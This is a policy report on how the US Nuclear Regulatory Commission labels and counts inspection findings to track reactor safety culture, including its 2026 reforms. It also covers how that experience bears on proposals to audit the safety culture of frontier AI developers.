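# The US nuclear regulator's safety-culture oversight as a template for frontier AI developers

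## How the NRC turns inspection findings into a view of safety culture

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's commercial nuclear power plants and inspects them for, among other things, weaknesses in safety culture. *Aspects Within the Cross-Cutting Areas* (2019), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, defines safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff commit together to putting safety ahead of competing goals. Because values can't be measured directly, the agency has assessed them through inspection findings. Inspectors document a specific failure, label the main weakness behind it, and watch whether the same label recurs at the same plant.

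Many people now want outsiders to audit the safety culture of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The NRC has been trying to do something similar at reactors for two decades, so its method is relevant beyond the nuclear industry.

### Findings, colours and the Action Matrix

The NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) since 2000 to inspect and assess operating reactors. Its basic unit is the inspection finding. When a licensee (the company licensed to operate a reactor) fails to meet a requirement or a standard, inspectors call the failure a performance deficiency. Under NRC screening guidance, a deficiency that is more than minor becomes a finding. The licensee must still correct a minor violation, but inspectors do not normally write it up.

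Each finding gets a colour for its safety significance: Green for very low, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. Licensees also report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, and these use the same colours. The NRC uses the findings and indicators to place each plant in the Action Matrix, a table that sets how strongly it responds. The table below simplifies the version in the October 2024 edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*. A "cornerstone" is one area of plant safety, such as the systems that limit the damage when something goes wrong, and a "strategic performance area" is a group of cornerstones.

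| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything Green | Routine ("baseline") inspection |
| 2 | One or two White inputs in a strategic performance area | Adds an inspection of the licensee's analysis and fixes |
| 3 | Three White inputs in one cornerstone or strategic performance area, or one Yellow | Adds a deeper inspection with some independent checking |
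| 4 | One Red, several Yellows, several degraded cornerstones, or one that stays degraded while other problems are open | Adds the broadest inspection; may order a shutdown |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Does not let the plant operate |

Three kinds of performance affect every cornerstone, and the NRC calls them cross-cutting areas. They are human performance; problem identification and resolution (PI&R), which is how well an organisation finds and fixes its own problems; and safety-conscious work environment (SCWE), which is whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. All three date from the start of the ROP, before anyone tied them to a safety-culture programme. According to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2007), the ROP's designers presumed that serious weaknesses in these areas would show up as results worse than Green.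 An event in 2002 cast doubt on that presumption.

### Davis-Besse and the choice of 2004

On 6 March 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a football in the head of the reactor pressure vessel. Boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and corroded the metal. According to *Safety Culture in the ROP*, an NRC training module for inspectors, the plant's operator itself identified safety culture as a root cause. The company had paid too little attention to nuclear safety and had not properly analysed what the problems meant for safety. Its repairs had dealt with symptoms, and it had not applied lessons from earlier operating experience.

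In September 2002, an NRC task force concluded that the agency's inspection and assessment of how workers could raise concerns had not identified existing problems at Davis-Besse (McKenna, 2023, *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review*).

In July 2004 the NRC's staff gave the commissioners who head the agency several options, including a new inspection process for assessing safety culture systematically, though the staff did not ask for permission to pursue it. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2004) records that on 30 August the commissioners rejected this option and told the staff to make better use of the cross-cutting areas. They also ruled out surveys of licensee personnel and wanted the staff to rely on "inspector observations and other indicators already available to the NRC". They asked whether "safety management" might be a better name for what the inspectors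 would be looking at. McKenna notes that they also rejected a regulation on safety culture.

Tying each sign of a weak culture to a documented failure gives licensees evidence they can examine and contest, whereas a general impression of people's attitudes is much easier to argue away. The drawback is that inspectors learn about culture mainly where it has already produced a fault worth writing up. Both sides still had concerns in 2006, when GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that it and others had found the Reactor Oversight Process's handling of safety culture to be a significant shortcoming, while some industry officials feared that the coming changes would make oversight too subjective.

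Those changes took effect on 1 July 2006, after public meetings with the industry and other outside parties. In the NRC's *Information on the Changes Made to the Reactor Oversight Process* (2006), a notice to licensees, the staff explained that it had kept the titles of the three areas and adjusted their contents to match what matters for safety culture. The categories for human-performance problems changed from personnel, resources and organisation to decision-making, resources, work control and work practices. SCWE, which had no subdivisions before, gained two.

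The list of 23 labels, called cross-cutting aspects, came later, from workshops that NRC staff, industry representatives and members of the public held between 2011 and 2013 to agree on a common vocabulary for safety culture. The workshops produced 40 attributes under ten broad traits. The NRC turned 23 of the attributes into labels for findings: 14 for human performance, six for problem identification and resolution, and three for safety-conscious work environment. It reserved another 12 for the deeper inspections that follow poor performance, and left the remaining five out of reactor oversight, including all four about a respectful work environment.

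The 12 reserved attributes include important ones, such as whether pay, sanctions and rewards favour safety, whether the plant's priorities do, and how leaders behave. The staff had made a similar split in 2006, explaining that routine inspections did not give ready access to matters such as accountability and safety policies. So the labels cover the part of safety culture that an inspector can assess while examining pumps, procedures and repair records.

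### From a fault to a label

Until the Commission voted in January 2026 to drop the 23 aspects, inspectors labelled a finding right after screening it, according to what had mainly caused it. The NRC defines an aspect as the primary cause of the deficiency or the most significant contributing one. The NRC's *Examples of Cross-Cutting Aspects* (2006) told inspectors to expect one principal cause and one label per finding, and to use their own judgement in picking the label. They could also leave a finding unlabelled, for instance if an old mistake no longer reflected how the plant worked.

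The aspects describe good practice, and an inspector applied one when the practice was missing. Three of them, in plain words:

- **Conservative Bias (H.14).** People show that a step is safe before taking it. They do not carry on until somebody shows that it is unsafe.
- **Resolution (P.3).** The organisation fixes known problems effectively, and as quickly as their importance demands.
- **Alternate Process for Raising Concerns (S.2).** Employees can take a safety concern to someone outside their own chain of management, in confidence, and get it resolved.

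A real finding from the NRC training module shows the simple case. After a relay in a backup power system failed in 2009, a licensee concluded that such relays needed replacing every ten years. Those still in service were already about eight years overdue. The licensee put the replacements into its normal overhaul schedule, which would have left some relays in service for 23 years, and did not check whether they could safely last that long. More failed in 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2014. Inspectors rated the finding Green and labelled it Resolution, which seems to be the only label that fits.

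Another case in the module is harder to classify. During a reactor startup in May 2011, operators pushed control rods back in to slow the heating and did not notice that they had stopped the chain reaction. They then withdrew the rods, did not notice that the reaction had restarted, and kept withdrawing them until the reactor shut down automatically. The inspectors found that managers had enforced standards poorly, operators had not followed procedures, and training had been ineffective. Each of these findings could plausibly fit another item on the list (Field Presence, Procedure Adherence, Training). The inspectors chose Avoid Complacency (H.12) because the crew had not used the usual techniques for catching human error or planned for the possibility of mistakes.

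That choice is defensible, but other inspectors might have chosen differently, which matters when someone counts the labels. Six faults with a common cause could be filed under three labels and appear unrelated. The evidence for a label was also often thin. The NRC noted in 2007 that licensees typically do a full root-cause evaluation for risk-significant problems and a lighter "apparent cause" evaluation for the rest. By McKenna's figure, 99% of the inputs to plant assessments are Green, so most labels presumably rested on the lighter evaluation.

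### From labels to a theme, and from a theme to an issue

Twice a year, the NRC's regional office counted the labels for each site over the previous four quarters, either January to December or July to June. A site with two reactors got one count. If enough findings shared an aspect, the region declared a cross-cutting theme. A cross-cutting issue (called a "substantive cross-cutting issue" until 2015) was more serious. It was a formal statement that the NRC was concerned about the licensee's performance in that area.

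The 2006 notice set the threshold at more than three findings in the same area with a common theme. By January 2007 the NRC had tightened the wording to define a theme as four or more findings with the same aspect. A theme became an issue after a single assessment if the region was also concerned about the scope of the licensee's efforts or its progress in dealing with the problem.

In April 2015 the NRC raised the number of findings needed to open an issue. McKenna reports that a 2014 internal review had concluded that the threshold of four gave licensees too little chance to act before they reached it. Staff set the new thresholds by looking for outliers among the findings from 2009 to 2013, and they removed the region's subjective judgement from the test.

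| | 2006–2015 | From April 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings sharing one aspect | 4 in four quarters | 6 in four quarters |
| Alternative route: total for a whole area | None | 20 in human performance or 12 in PI&R |
| Regional concern about the licensee's response | Required for an issue | Not required |
| How long a theme must last to become an issue | One assessment | Three consecutive assessments |

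Area totals partly solve the labelling problem. If inspectors scatter related faults over several human-performance aspects, the faults still count toward the area's total, although it takes 20 of them to reach the threshold.

The persistence requirement is a bigger change than it looks. Assessments come every six months and each covers twelve months, so consecutive assessments overlap, but the first and third of any three in a row share no findings. A site therefore needed at least twelve findings with the same label over two years to go from a clean record to an issue by the single-aspect route. Under the old rule, four in one year could be enough.

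The NRC used different triggers for SCWE, with no counting involved. Over an 18-month window, any one of these was enough for a theme:

- a finding with a SCWE label, if the effect went beyond a single individual;
- a chilling effect letter, which the NRC sends when it is worried that workers at a site have become reluctant to raise concerns, if the licensee had received one in that time or one was still open;
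- enforcement action at one of the three highest severity levels, or a confirmatory order, over discrimination against someone who had raised a safety concern.

A threshold of one makes sense here, since employees who are afraid to speak will not provide evidence regularly. The NRC opened a safety conscious work environment (SCWE) issue only at the fourth consecutive assessment with the same theme, reasoning that a climate of fear takes time to repair. Even then, the region could hold off if the licensee had made sufficient progress.

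The NRC reported an open issue in a public assessment letter and followed up with inspections, but the issue carried no fine and did not move the plant in the Action Matrix. If the issue was still open at the next assessment, the region could ask for a written reply, hold a meeting, or request that the licensee commission a study of its own safety culture. After that, senior NRC officials could ask to meet the company's board. Closing an issue also involved judgement, because a region could do so while the counts were still over the threshold if it had gained enough confidence in the licensee's efforts.

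### An invented plant under both sets of rules

In a hypothetical example, inspectors document 22 findings at one site in a calendar year, all Green, and label 18 of them. Twelve labels are in human performance and six are in PI&R. Six of the human performance labels are for the same aspect, Avoid Complacency, and no other aspect appears more than twice. The findings are spread over several cornerstones.

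| Test | The site's count | 2006–2015 rules | Rules from April 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same aspect | 6 | Over the threshold of 4: theme | Exactly at the threshold of 6: theme |
| All human performance | 12 | No such test | Below 20 |
| All PI&R | 6 | No such test | Below 12 |
| Result after this assessment | | Issue, if the region is concerned about the response | Theme only |

The region could open an issue straight away under the older rules, but now it notes the theme in its letter and waits. If Avoid Complacency still appears six times in the July-to-June count, and six times again in the following calendar year, the region opens an issue about a year later than it could have before.

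The later rules delay the request for a safety-culture study by less. In 2006, the NRC could request one at the third consecutive letter raising the same issue, and by 2024 it could do so at the second. If the pattern at the hypothetical site held, the NRC could have requested a study no earlier than the third assessment under the 2006 rules and the fourth under the later ones.

The single-aspect test is also sensitive to how a single finding is labelled. If an inspector had labelled one of the six findings Procedure Adherence, the count would have been five, which is too few for a theme under the 2015 rules but enough under the older threshold. The site stays in Column 1 however the findings are labelled, because every finding is Green.

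### When the NRC looks at the culture itself

Either themes and issues or the Action Matrix can lead the NRC to look more closely at a plant's safety culture. Under the Action Matrix, the NRC increases its scrutiny as a plant's performance gets worse.

In Column 2, the inspectors mostly review the licensee's own analysis of why it received a White result, verifying that it properly considered safety culture as a possible cause. McKenna points out that the procedure gives them no option to assess the culture themselves.

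When a plant is in Column 3 of the NRC's Action Matrix, inspectors must judge for themselves whether a weakness in safety culture caused the problem or contributed significantly to it. They typically do this through a limited number of interviews and focus groups with plant staff. If they find such a weakness and the licensee had not recognised it, the NRC can ask for an independent safety culture assessment. By "independent" the NRC means that the people running the assessment have no responsibility for the areas under study, though they may work for the licensee.

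Until the end of 2015, two White inputs in one cornerstone were enough to put a plant in Column 3. The Commission then raised the number to three, so a plant with two now gets the Column 2 check.

When a plant is in Column 4 of the Action Matrix, the NRC expects the licensee to hire a third party to assess its safety culture. The NRC then reviews the result and carries out its own assessment. Qualified assessors interview people across the organisation, run focus groups, watch meetings and plant work for patterns of behaviour, and read procedures and training material. In 2004, the commissioners declined to make a similar kind of assessment routine. NRC staff can rely on the third party's work instead of doing their own assessment if they have validated its methods and conclusions. Without that validation, skipping the NRC's assessment counts as a deviation from the Action Matrix and needs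 approval from the agency's top staff official.

Labels and open issues may indicate that a safety culture is deteriorating, but under its own rule the NRC draws conclusions about the culture only from direct assessments by qualified staff.

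## What the scheme's record shows, and what the NRC changed in 2026

NRC staff reviewed the labelling scheme in 2014, 2020 and 2023. For the 2023 review, which McKenna signed, a team from several NRC offices examined data from 2007 to 2021. Among other things, they asked whether a plant that received many labels in one year was more likely to get into trouble the next.

### Do the labels predict trouble?

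The team looked at plants in Column 1, where inspection is routine. They counted each plant's labels over a year and the allegations the NRC received about it. They then recorded whether, in the following year, the plant moved to a higher column, whether it had a "precursor" event (roughly, one with at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage), and whether the NRC sent a special inspection after an event.

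The strongest link was between labels and a move to a higher column. The table gives figures for the plants with the most labels, roughly the top tenth. The ratios are calculated from the published percentages.

| Labels in one year | Moved to a higher column the next year | Moved, among plants with fewer labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or more in human performance | 42.4% | 17.5% | 2.4 |
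| 6 or more in PI&R | 43.2% | 17.0% | 2.5 |

Plants with a high count were roughly two and a half times as likely to move to a higher column, but most of them (57.6% and 56.8%) stayed in Column 1. If flagged plants made up a tenth of Column 1, they accounted for only about a fifth of the moves to a higher column, so the flag missed most of them. The flag is good enough for deciding where to send an inspector for an extra week, but not for concluding that a particular plant has a bad culture.

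It is also unclear whether the labels predict bigger faults any better than the number of findings does. Inspectors labelled about 80% of Green findings every year, so a plant with many findings would nearly always have many labels. Neither the main text of the review nor its background attachment adjusts for the number of findings. One could test this by comparing plants that had equally many findings but different labels, or by checking whether the number of findings predicts just as well on its own. Without such a test, the figures suggest that many small faults tend to precede a bigger one, but they don't show that naming the cause of each fault improves the prediction.

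Part of the gap may also be due to when the plants were inspected. The cut-offs of 14 and 6 are the same for all fifteen years, but the number of Green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the NRC changed how it screened them. King's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that more serious findings also fell, with a yearly average since 2015 about 70% below that of 2000–2014. Most of the high-count plants therefore probably come from the earlier years, when moves to a higher column were probably also more common. King also reports that NRC regions differed in how many Green findings they documented, with the largest disparity in 2013, so a plant's count depended partly on which office inspected it.

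There is also a bias in the other direction, because if a licensee noticed its high count and fixed the problem, the data show a false alarm even though the warning worked. McKenna thinks this has likely happened but says nobody can measure how often. Overall, the association is probably real, but the labels' own contribution is likely smaller than the ratios suggest.

### Warnings that changed little

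The 2014 review found no correlation between formal cross-cutting issues and plants' performance in the Action Matrix. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because a formal issue then required the NRC region to be concerned about the licensee's response, whereas the 2023 team counted labels whether or not anyone had opened an issue. The 2014 reviewers also found that some licensees had carried several issues through several assessments without taking meaningful action.

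The 2023 review contains some examples of how this went:

- **Browns Ferry (Alabama).** The NRC used every option the programme gave it to respond to long-standing issues. Its later review of the case called these efforts "ineffective in creating substantial and sustained improvement". The plant ended up in Column 4.
- **Pilgrim (Massachusetts).** The regional office identified two themes and documented why neither amounted to a formal issue, as the rules allowed. This plant also ended up in Column 4.
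- **Grand Gulf (Mississippi).** Inspectors had recorded concerns about safety culture since 2016, and the plant stood out for its number of human performance labels. It reached the threshold for a theme but never had a formal issue. After three White inputs in one cornerstone within four years, it received a Yellow in 2020.

Under the pre-2015 rules, two White inputs in that cornerstone would have put Grand Gulf in Column 3, where the NRC could have examined its culture directly. McKenna thinks this might have prevented some of what followed. Some NRC staff and managers disagreed with the criticism, arguing that the Commission had deliberately raised the threshold for all significant oversight, including oversight of culture.

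Inspectors used the safety-conscious work environment labels only three times in fifteen years, at Peach Bottom in 2007, Watts Bar in 2016 and Wolf Creek in 2017. This is not very surprising, since an inspector examining a failed pump can rarely show that fear of speaking up was the main cause. The NRC mostly learned about such problems from allegations, which trained assessors followed up with interviews. In one case, the NRC asked a licensee to look into its radiation protection department. The licensee found that employees were reluctant to raise concerns and fixed the problem before the department's performance declined.

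The Commission had wanted an early warning, but McKenna found that oversight of safety culture worked best at plants whose performance had already declined the most. It was "highly effective" in Column 4, mostly effective in Column 3 and partially effective in Columns 1 and 2. In those first two columns, the labels provided useful information, but the programme only partly succeeded in getting licensees to act on it.

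The evidence for Column 4 is encouraging but limited. Five plants had a full NRC safety culture assessment while in Column 4, and none had returned to Column 3 or 4 by the time of the review. But those plants also went through the NRC's broadest inspection and large improvement programmes, so it is hard to say how much the assessment contributed.

The team recommended letting inspectors assess culture themselves in Column 2, training them better, and widening the follow-up procedure for safety-conscious work environment to cover all of safety culture. One version of the last proposal was to assess every plant routinely every two or three years, with each assessment taking an estimated 60 to 80 inspection hours. The commissioners had rejected routine assessments in 2004. Regional managers suggested a option that would take less work: raising safety-culture concerns with licensees after the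 NRC's quarterly reviews. In October 2024, the NRC added guidance on such concerns to those reviews.

### The proposal to cut 23 labels to three

By 2025 the NRC was under pressure to inspect less. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed it to look for efficiencies in its inspections, and an executive order of May 2025 required it to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to "reduce unnecessary burdens". *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025; SECY-25-0045) presented the staff's first set of proposals two weeks after the order.

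Gavrilas reports that since the thresholds went up in 2015, licensees had reached a theme 12 times by the total for a whole area and six times by a single aspect. The NRC had opened two formal issues, one in safety-conscious work environment and a recent one in human performance. The old threshold of four findings would have produced 89 themes, half of them lasting only one assessment. Gavrilas concludes that licensees correct such problems without the NRC having to open an issue. They may well do so, but a count that has just crossed a threshold will often drop back by chance, and findings were becoming rarer for unrelated reasons.

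The staff's main complaint was that the labels were subjective. A cause analysis often identifies several weaknesses, but the inspector had to pick one. As a site approached the threshold for a theme, inspectors and licensees put more effort into deciding which label was right. That is to be expected when a count triggers a consequence, and it takes time away from the fault itself. Some inspectors also thought the programme was ineffective because the thresholds were too high and there were too many labels.

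Gavrilas gave the commissioners three options:

1. **Keep the scheme.** Everyone understands it, and licensees already act on individual labels. The arguments over which label to choose would continue.
2. **Label findings only by area.** This would reduce 23 labels to three and save time. Licensees would get a less specific pointer to what had gone wrong.
3. **Abolish the scheme.** Some stakeholders wanted this because licensees already monitor their own safety culture. It would remove the only part of the Reactor Oversight Process that tracks safety culture.

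The staff recommended the second option. They also considered labelling findings by the ten broad safety-culture traits, but expected this to save almost no effort.

One of the arguments for the area labels is weak. Themes had occurred twice as often by area as by aspect, which Gavrilas takes as a sign that the area totals are the stronger indicator. But how often a theme occurs depends on the threshold set for it, so comparing the two indicators would require knowing what happened to the plants afterwards.

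Gavrilas also misdescribes the 2023 result, saying that plants that "reached cross-cutting theme thresholds" were at least twice as likely to leave Column 1. The review's published percentages are for plants with at least 14 human performance labels or six PI&R labels, while the area thresholds for a theme are 20 and 12. A site with 15 human performance labels is therefore in the higher-risk group but below the area threshold for a theme. The evidence supports paying attention to high counts, but it doesn't show that the NRC set its thresholds at the right level.

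### Three votes to two

The five commissioners voted in writing between September and December 2025, on response sheets headed *SECY-25-0045*. The table shows their votes on the labels and on a related proposal to stop several White inputs from adding up to Column 3. Weaver's votes come from the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026), which lists him as approving, with no disapproval.

| Commissioner | Cut the labels to three | Stop White inputs adding up |
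|---|---|---|
| Wright | No | Yes |
| Crowell | No | No |
| Marzano | Yes | No |
| Nieh | Yes | Yes |
| Weaver | Yes | Yes |

The two who opposed the new labels had different reasons. Wright (2025), then chairman, thought the programme would still be "too subjective". But he didn't want to lose its insights into safety culture, and asked the staff to explore objective ways to evaluate it. Crowell valued the scheme as an early indication of declining performance. He wanted the staff to work out the right thresholds before simplifying anything.

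Marzano approved the three labels as a step towards objectivity, but wanted the staff to revisit the thresholds or find a more objective way of identifying a theme. Nieh (2025) approved them because many stakeholders doubted that choosing between aspects was worth the effort. He cautioned against the search Wright wanted because the NRC has few experts in behavioural science or safety culture. He thought the NRC already learned enough from resident inspectors, the inspections that follow poor performance and the industry's own monitoring.

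The votes reflected a disagreement about what the scheme is for. Nieh, explaining his vote on White findings, wrote that the Reactor Oversight Process "was not designed to be a predictive program". McKenna had called the safety-culture part of it "deliberately proactive". McKenna's view fits the history better. The stated aim of the 2006 changes was to encourage licensees to act before performance declined significantly, and that is still the manual's stated reason for opening a cross-cutting issue.

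On 26 January 2026, the Commission decided to adopt the three labels and stop adding up White inputs. The decision also included Marzano's request to re-evaluate the thresholds, but not Wright's search for objective measures of culture. Three labels should lead to fewer arguments than 23, since nobody has to choose between Avoid Complacency and Procedure Adherence any more. Inspectors still have to decide whether a fault was mainly one of human performance or of fixing known problems, which can also take judgement.

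### What has changed since the decision

The NRC put the decision into its assessment manual on 14 May 2026. A theme now requires 20 findings in human performance or 12 in PI&R, the same area totals as in 2015. Six findings that share one aspect are no longer enough. A single finding can still produce a theme in safety-conscious work environment. The 23 aspects remain as reference material, which the manual allows inspectors to consult when choosing an area. The NRC's *Table of Contents* (2026) for the inspection manual still listed the 2019 chapter on them in July.

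The hypothetical plant from the previous section, with 12 human performance labels and six PI&R labels in a year, had a theme under both earlier sets of rules. It has none under the current rules, although those six PI&R labels would have put it in the 2023 review's higher-risk group.

**White findings.** Column 3 now requires a Yellow input. A White finding that the licensee itself identified no longer counts in the Action Matrix, although the NRC still inspects the correction. These changes delay when inspectors must judge for themselves whether safety culture contributed to a plant's problems. Both sides had cited the fact that no plant had entered Column 3 through accumulated White inputs since 2015. Gavrilas took it to mean that little would be lost, while Crowell thought it might mean that the programme was working as intended.

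The NRC has partly made up for this in Column 2. According to an NRC change notice of 14 May 2026, inspectors there now have guidance on using the follow-up procedure for safety-conscious work environment if they identify a safety-culture problem. This partly meets the 2023 team's recommendation, though when the team did its review, the procedure covered only safety-conscious work environment.

**Inspection hours.** King proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year. The main justification was that plants had improved. Precursor events had fallen by about 60% over 25 years, and unplanned reactor shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the process's first five years.

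The Commission approved the plan with changes on 25 March 2026. The staff had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the Commission chose every three years, which removes about 117 hours a year. The Commission also kept a routine team inspection of PI&R, which the staff had wanted to reserve for plants with signs of trouble, and this adds 35 hours a year. Together these would lower the total from 1,245 hours to roughly 1,160 if nothing else changed. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gives the reduction as 38%.

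The PI&R team inspection matters for safety culture because it examines how a licensee deals with its own problems. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes*, it will now take place every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four, and cover one area instead of four. The remaining area is the corrective action programme, the licensee's system for recording and fixing problems. The inspection will no longer cover self-assessments, the use of operating experience or the safety-conscious work environment, though King planned for resident inspectors to keep monitoring the last of these.

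There was a reasonable case for a smaller team inspection. King reports that the PI&R procedure as a whole produced 972 findings in ten years, more than any other, and that 12 of them were White. None of the 12 came from the team inspection. But this measures only whether the team inspection catches serious faults, and the labelling scheme relies mostly on Green findings. Some in the industry wanted to go further. At a public meeting in September 2025, industry representatives pointed to a recommendation that the NRC stop inspecting safety-conscious work environment altogether, on the grounds that its policy on the subject has no regulatory basis (Benney, 2025, *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*).

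A change in what counts as a finding may affect the scheme more than the loss of hours. Under the approach the Commission approved in March, inspectors generally document a fault as a finding only if it had an actual impact, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that could not do its job. A backup relay years past its replacement date would probably count as minor as long as it remained reliable. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the revised guidance as adding numerical thresholds and set questions early in the screening. These should make decisions more consistent.

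It should also mean fewer Green findings, and so fewer labels. King listed this as a drawback, saying it might affect cross-cutting issues. At least one internal dissent about the screening change went to the commissioners in a non-public enclosure. The thresholds of 20 and 12 are based on data from years when inspectors documented far more findings. Unless the NRC lowers them, themes in human performance and PI&R are likely to become very rare, even at plants where the culture is getting worse. The staff aim to finish reviewing the new inspection programme's effectiveness by December 2028.

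## What has been proposed for AI developers, and how their safety culture is overseen now

No published proposal appears to adapt the NRC's labels, or its counting of them, to AI developers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and describes no such proposal. This literature mostly uses the NRC as a model of a strong independent agency. Some authors want outsiders to judge a developer's safety culture, but by a method closer to the NRC's direct assessments in Column 4, with interviews and document reviews.

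### Proposals for auditing culture

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, contains the most detailed proposal. It calls for auditors to examine the whole company: its models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, which includes safety culture. Some of its 48 authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits.

Their main reason is that an audit can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company, since a flagship product may be well controlled while an internal tool with broader permissions is not. Examining governance also helps auditors judge how far to trust the other evidence a company gives them. If they learn in interviews that staff in one area habitually cut corners, they should look more closely at the technical safeguards there.

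Brundage and colleagues take their idea of culture from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They cite Chernobyl as an accident with human and organisational causes as well as technical ones. Researchers in this tradition rank cultures from "pathological", where people blame each other and deny problems, to "generative", where people look for hidden weaknesses. An auditor should find out where a company falls on that scale, not just check that it has safety policies.

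However, a formal assessment of culture comes late in the scheme. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which give increasing confidence in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length | Main work on the organisation | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Read documents; interview key staff about governance and reporting lines | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Read decision records; interview staff across departments about how practice compares with policy | $1 million or more |
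| AAL-3 | Several years | Review major decisions as they happen; formally assess safety culture | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Use several independent teams; make unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimates that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon. A company could therefore follow the near-term advice in full without anyone formally assessing its culture, although the AAL-2 interviews would provide some of the same information.

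The NRC reserves its full safety-culture assessment for plants that are already performing badly. Under the audit proposal, the depth of an assessment depends mainly on how much confidence people need in the result, so a company with no serious incidents could still get a full assessment. This would avoid the NRC's problem of examining culture most thoroughly only after performance has declined, but it would cost much more per company.

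*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends a treaty that would require a governance audit, including a check on safety culture, for any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose assessors visit nuclear facilities, read documents and interview staff. They examine attitudes to safety, how well people understand the risks, communication and the allocation of resources.

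The review suggests that accredited private firms could do this work for AI. It lists governance audits among the measures governments could introduce fairly readily, because other high-risk industries already have them. It says governments should pause a model's development if public evaluators find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, but it doesn't say what they should do if an audit finds a poor safety culture.

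David Manheim is more doubtful about audits in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), which the review cites. He argues that audits and standards become box-ticking where people don't care about safety, so audits help most at companies that already give safety priority. In the near term, audits could at least make it widely known that a company lacks a safety culture. The NRC's experience at Browns Ferry fits this view.

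### Proposals for overseeing the whole company

Some proposals would give outsiders a reason to study a developer's organisation but would not ask them to assess its culture. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that US rules for frontier AI should focus on large developers more than on particular models or uses. For example, the rules might cover a company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

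One paper points out that some serious risks don't come from the properties of any model. A developer might fail to vet employees who could sabotage its systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. The paper compares developers to banks, where a failure of process can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. The strictest option it describes, but doesn't endorse, is nuclear regulation, with site-specific licences, continuous inspection and intensive operator training. Its milder options include a chief risk officer who reports to the board and independent auditors for especially risky decisions.

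The paper therefore contributes mostly a legal basis for overseeing safety culture. A regulator with authority over a company could ask why it keeps failing to fix known problems, which would be difficult for a regulator with authority only over models.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, goes further and proposes a standing federal team to examine each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The examiners would check whether the developer follows its published safety framework and whether that framework meets minimum federal standards. Private firms might eventually help with the first check, but the government would always do the second. An incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure could lead to an extra examination.

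This is close to what the NRC's resident inspectors do, although ARI takes the idea from banking. The examiners would work from the framework and the federal standards, so whether they judged culture would depend largely on what those documents required.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for a federal law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check how the company implements its safety framework, as well as its internal controls and governance structures. The auditor could learn a lot about the company's safety culture this way, but OpenAI doesn't list culture as something to audit.

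### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz collects the usual objections to nuclear models for AI. AI is software, so it is hard to detect and monitor. It also changes much faster than nuclear technology did. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology at first. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the agreement about nuclear dangers that followed Hiroshima. More generally, history happened only once, so nobody can check what a different policy would have done.

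Hatz still finds the comparison useful because it supplies concepts, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. This is a good defence of the literature as a whole, but it doesn't justify copying an inspection scheme, because Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires a closer match.

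Several of the objections, though, apply more to a comparison with nuclear weapons than to one with reactors. The difficulty of detecting software is a serious problem for arms control, where an inspector may have to find a hidden programme. It matters much less when assessing whether engineers at a known company feel able to raise a concern. Private ownership hardly distinguishes AI from nuclear power, since private companies run most US power reactors.

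The objections about speed and disagreement are stronger. An NRC inspector usually has a requirement or standard to work from, and can establish that something went wrong before asking about the cause, whereas at an AI developer people may not agree that anything went wrong.

Hatz finds that the works on domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic about adapting methods from other industries. One suggestion in them is that private auditors examine governance and security under public oversight, while public bodies run the most safety-critical tests of models. The private auditors would probably also assess safety culture.

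### Who judges developers now

None of the main arrangements in force now or due by the end of 2026 clearly requires an outsider to judge a developer's safety culture, though the EU's comes closest.

| Arrangement | Who judges | On what evidence | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with the European Commission overseeing it | The developer's documents and anything the Commission obtains | Fines and limits on market access under the AI Act |
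| California's SB 53 | Mainly the courts and the state attorney general | Employees' disclosures and complaints | Court orders over retaliation; fines for breaking the safety rules |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Six staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Access similar to an employee's | Publication |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Four outside organisations | Access within an agreed scope | Publication, with possible redactions and delays |
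| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | Standards for internal controls are still to come | Voluntary commitments |

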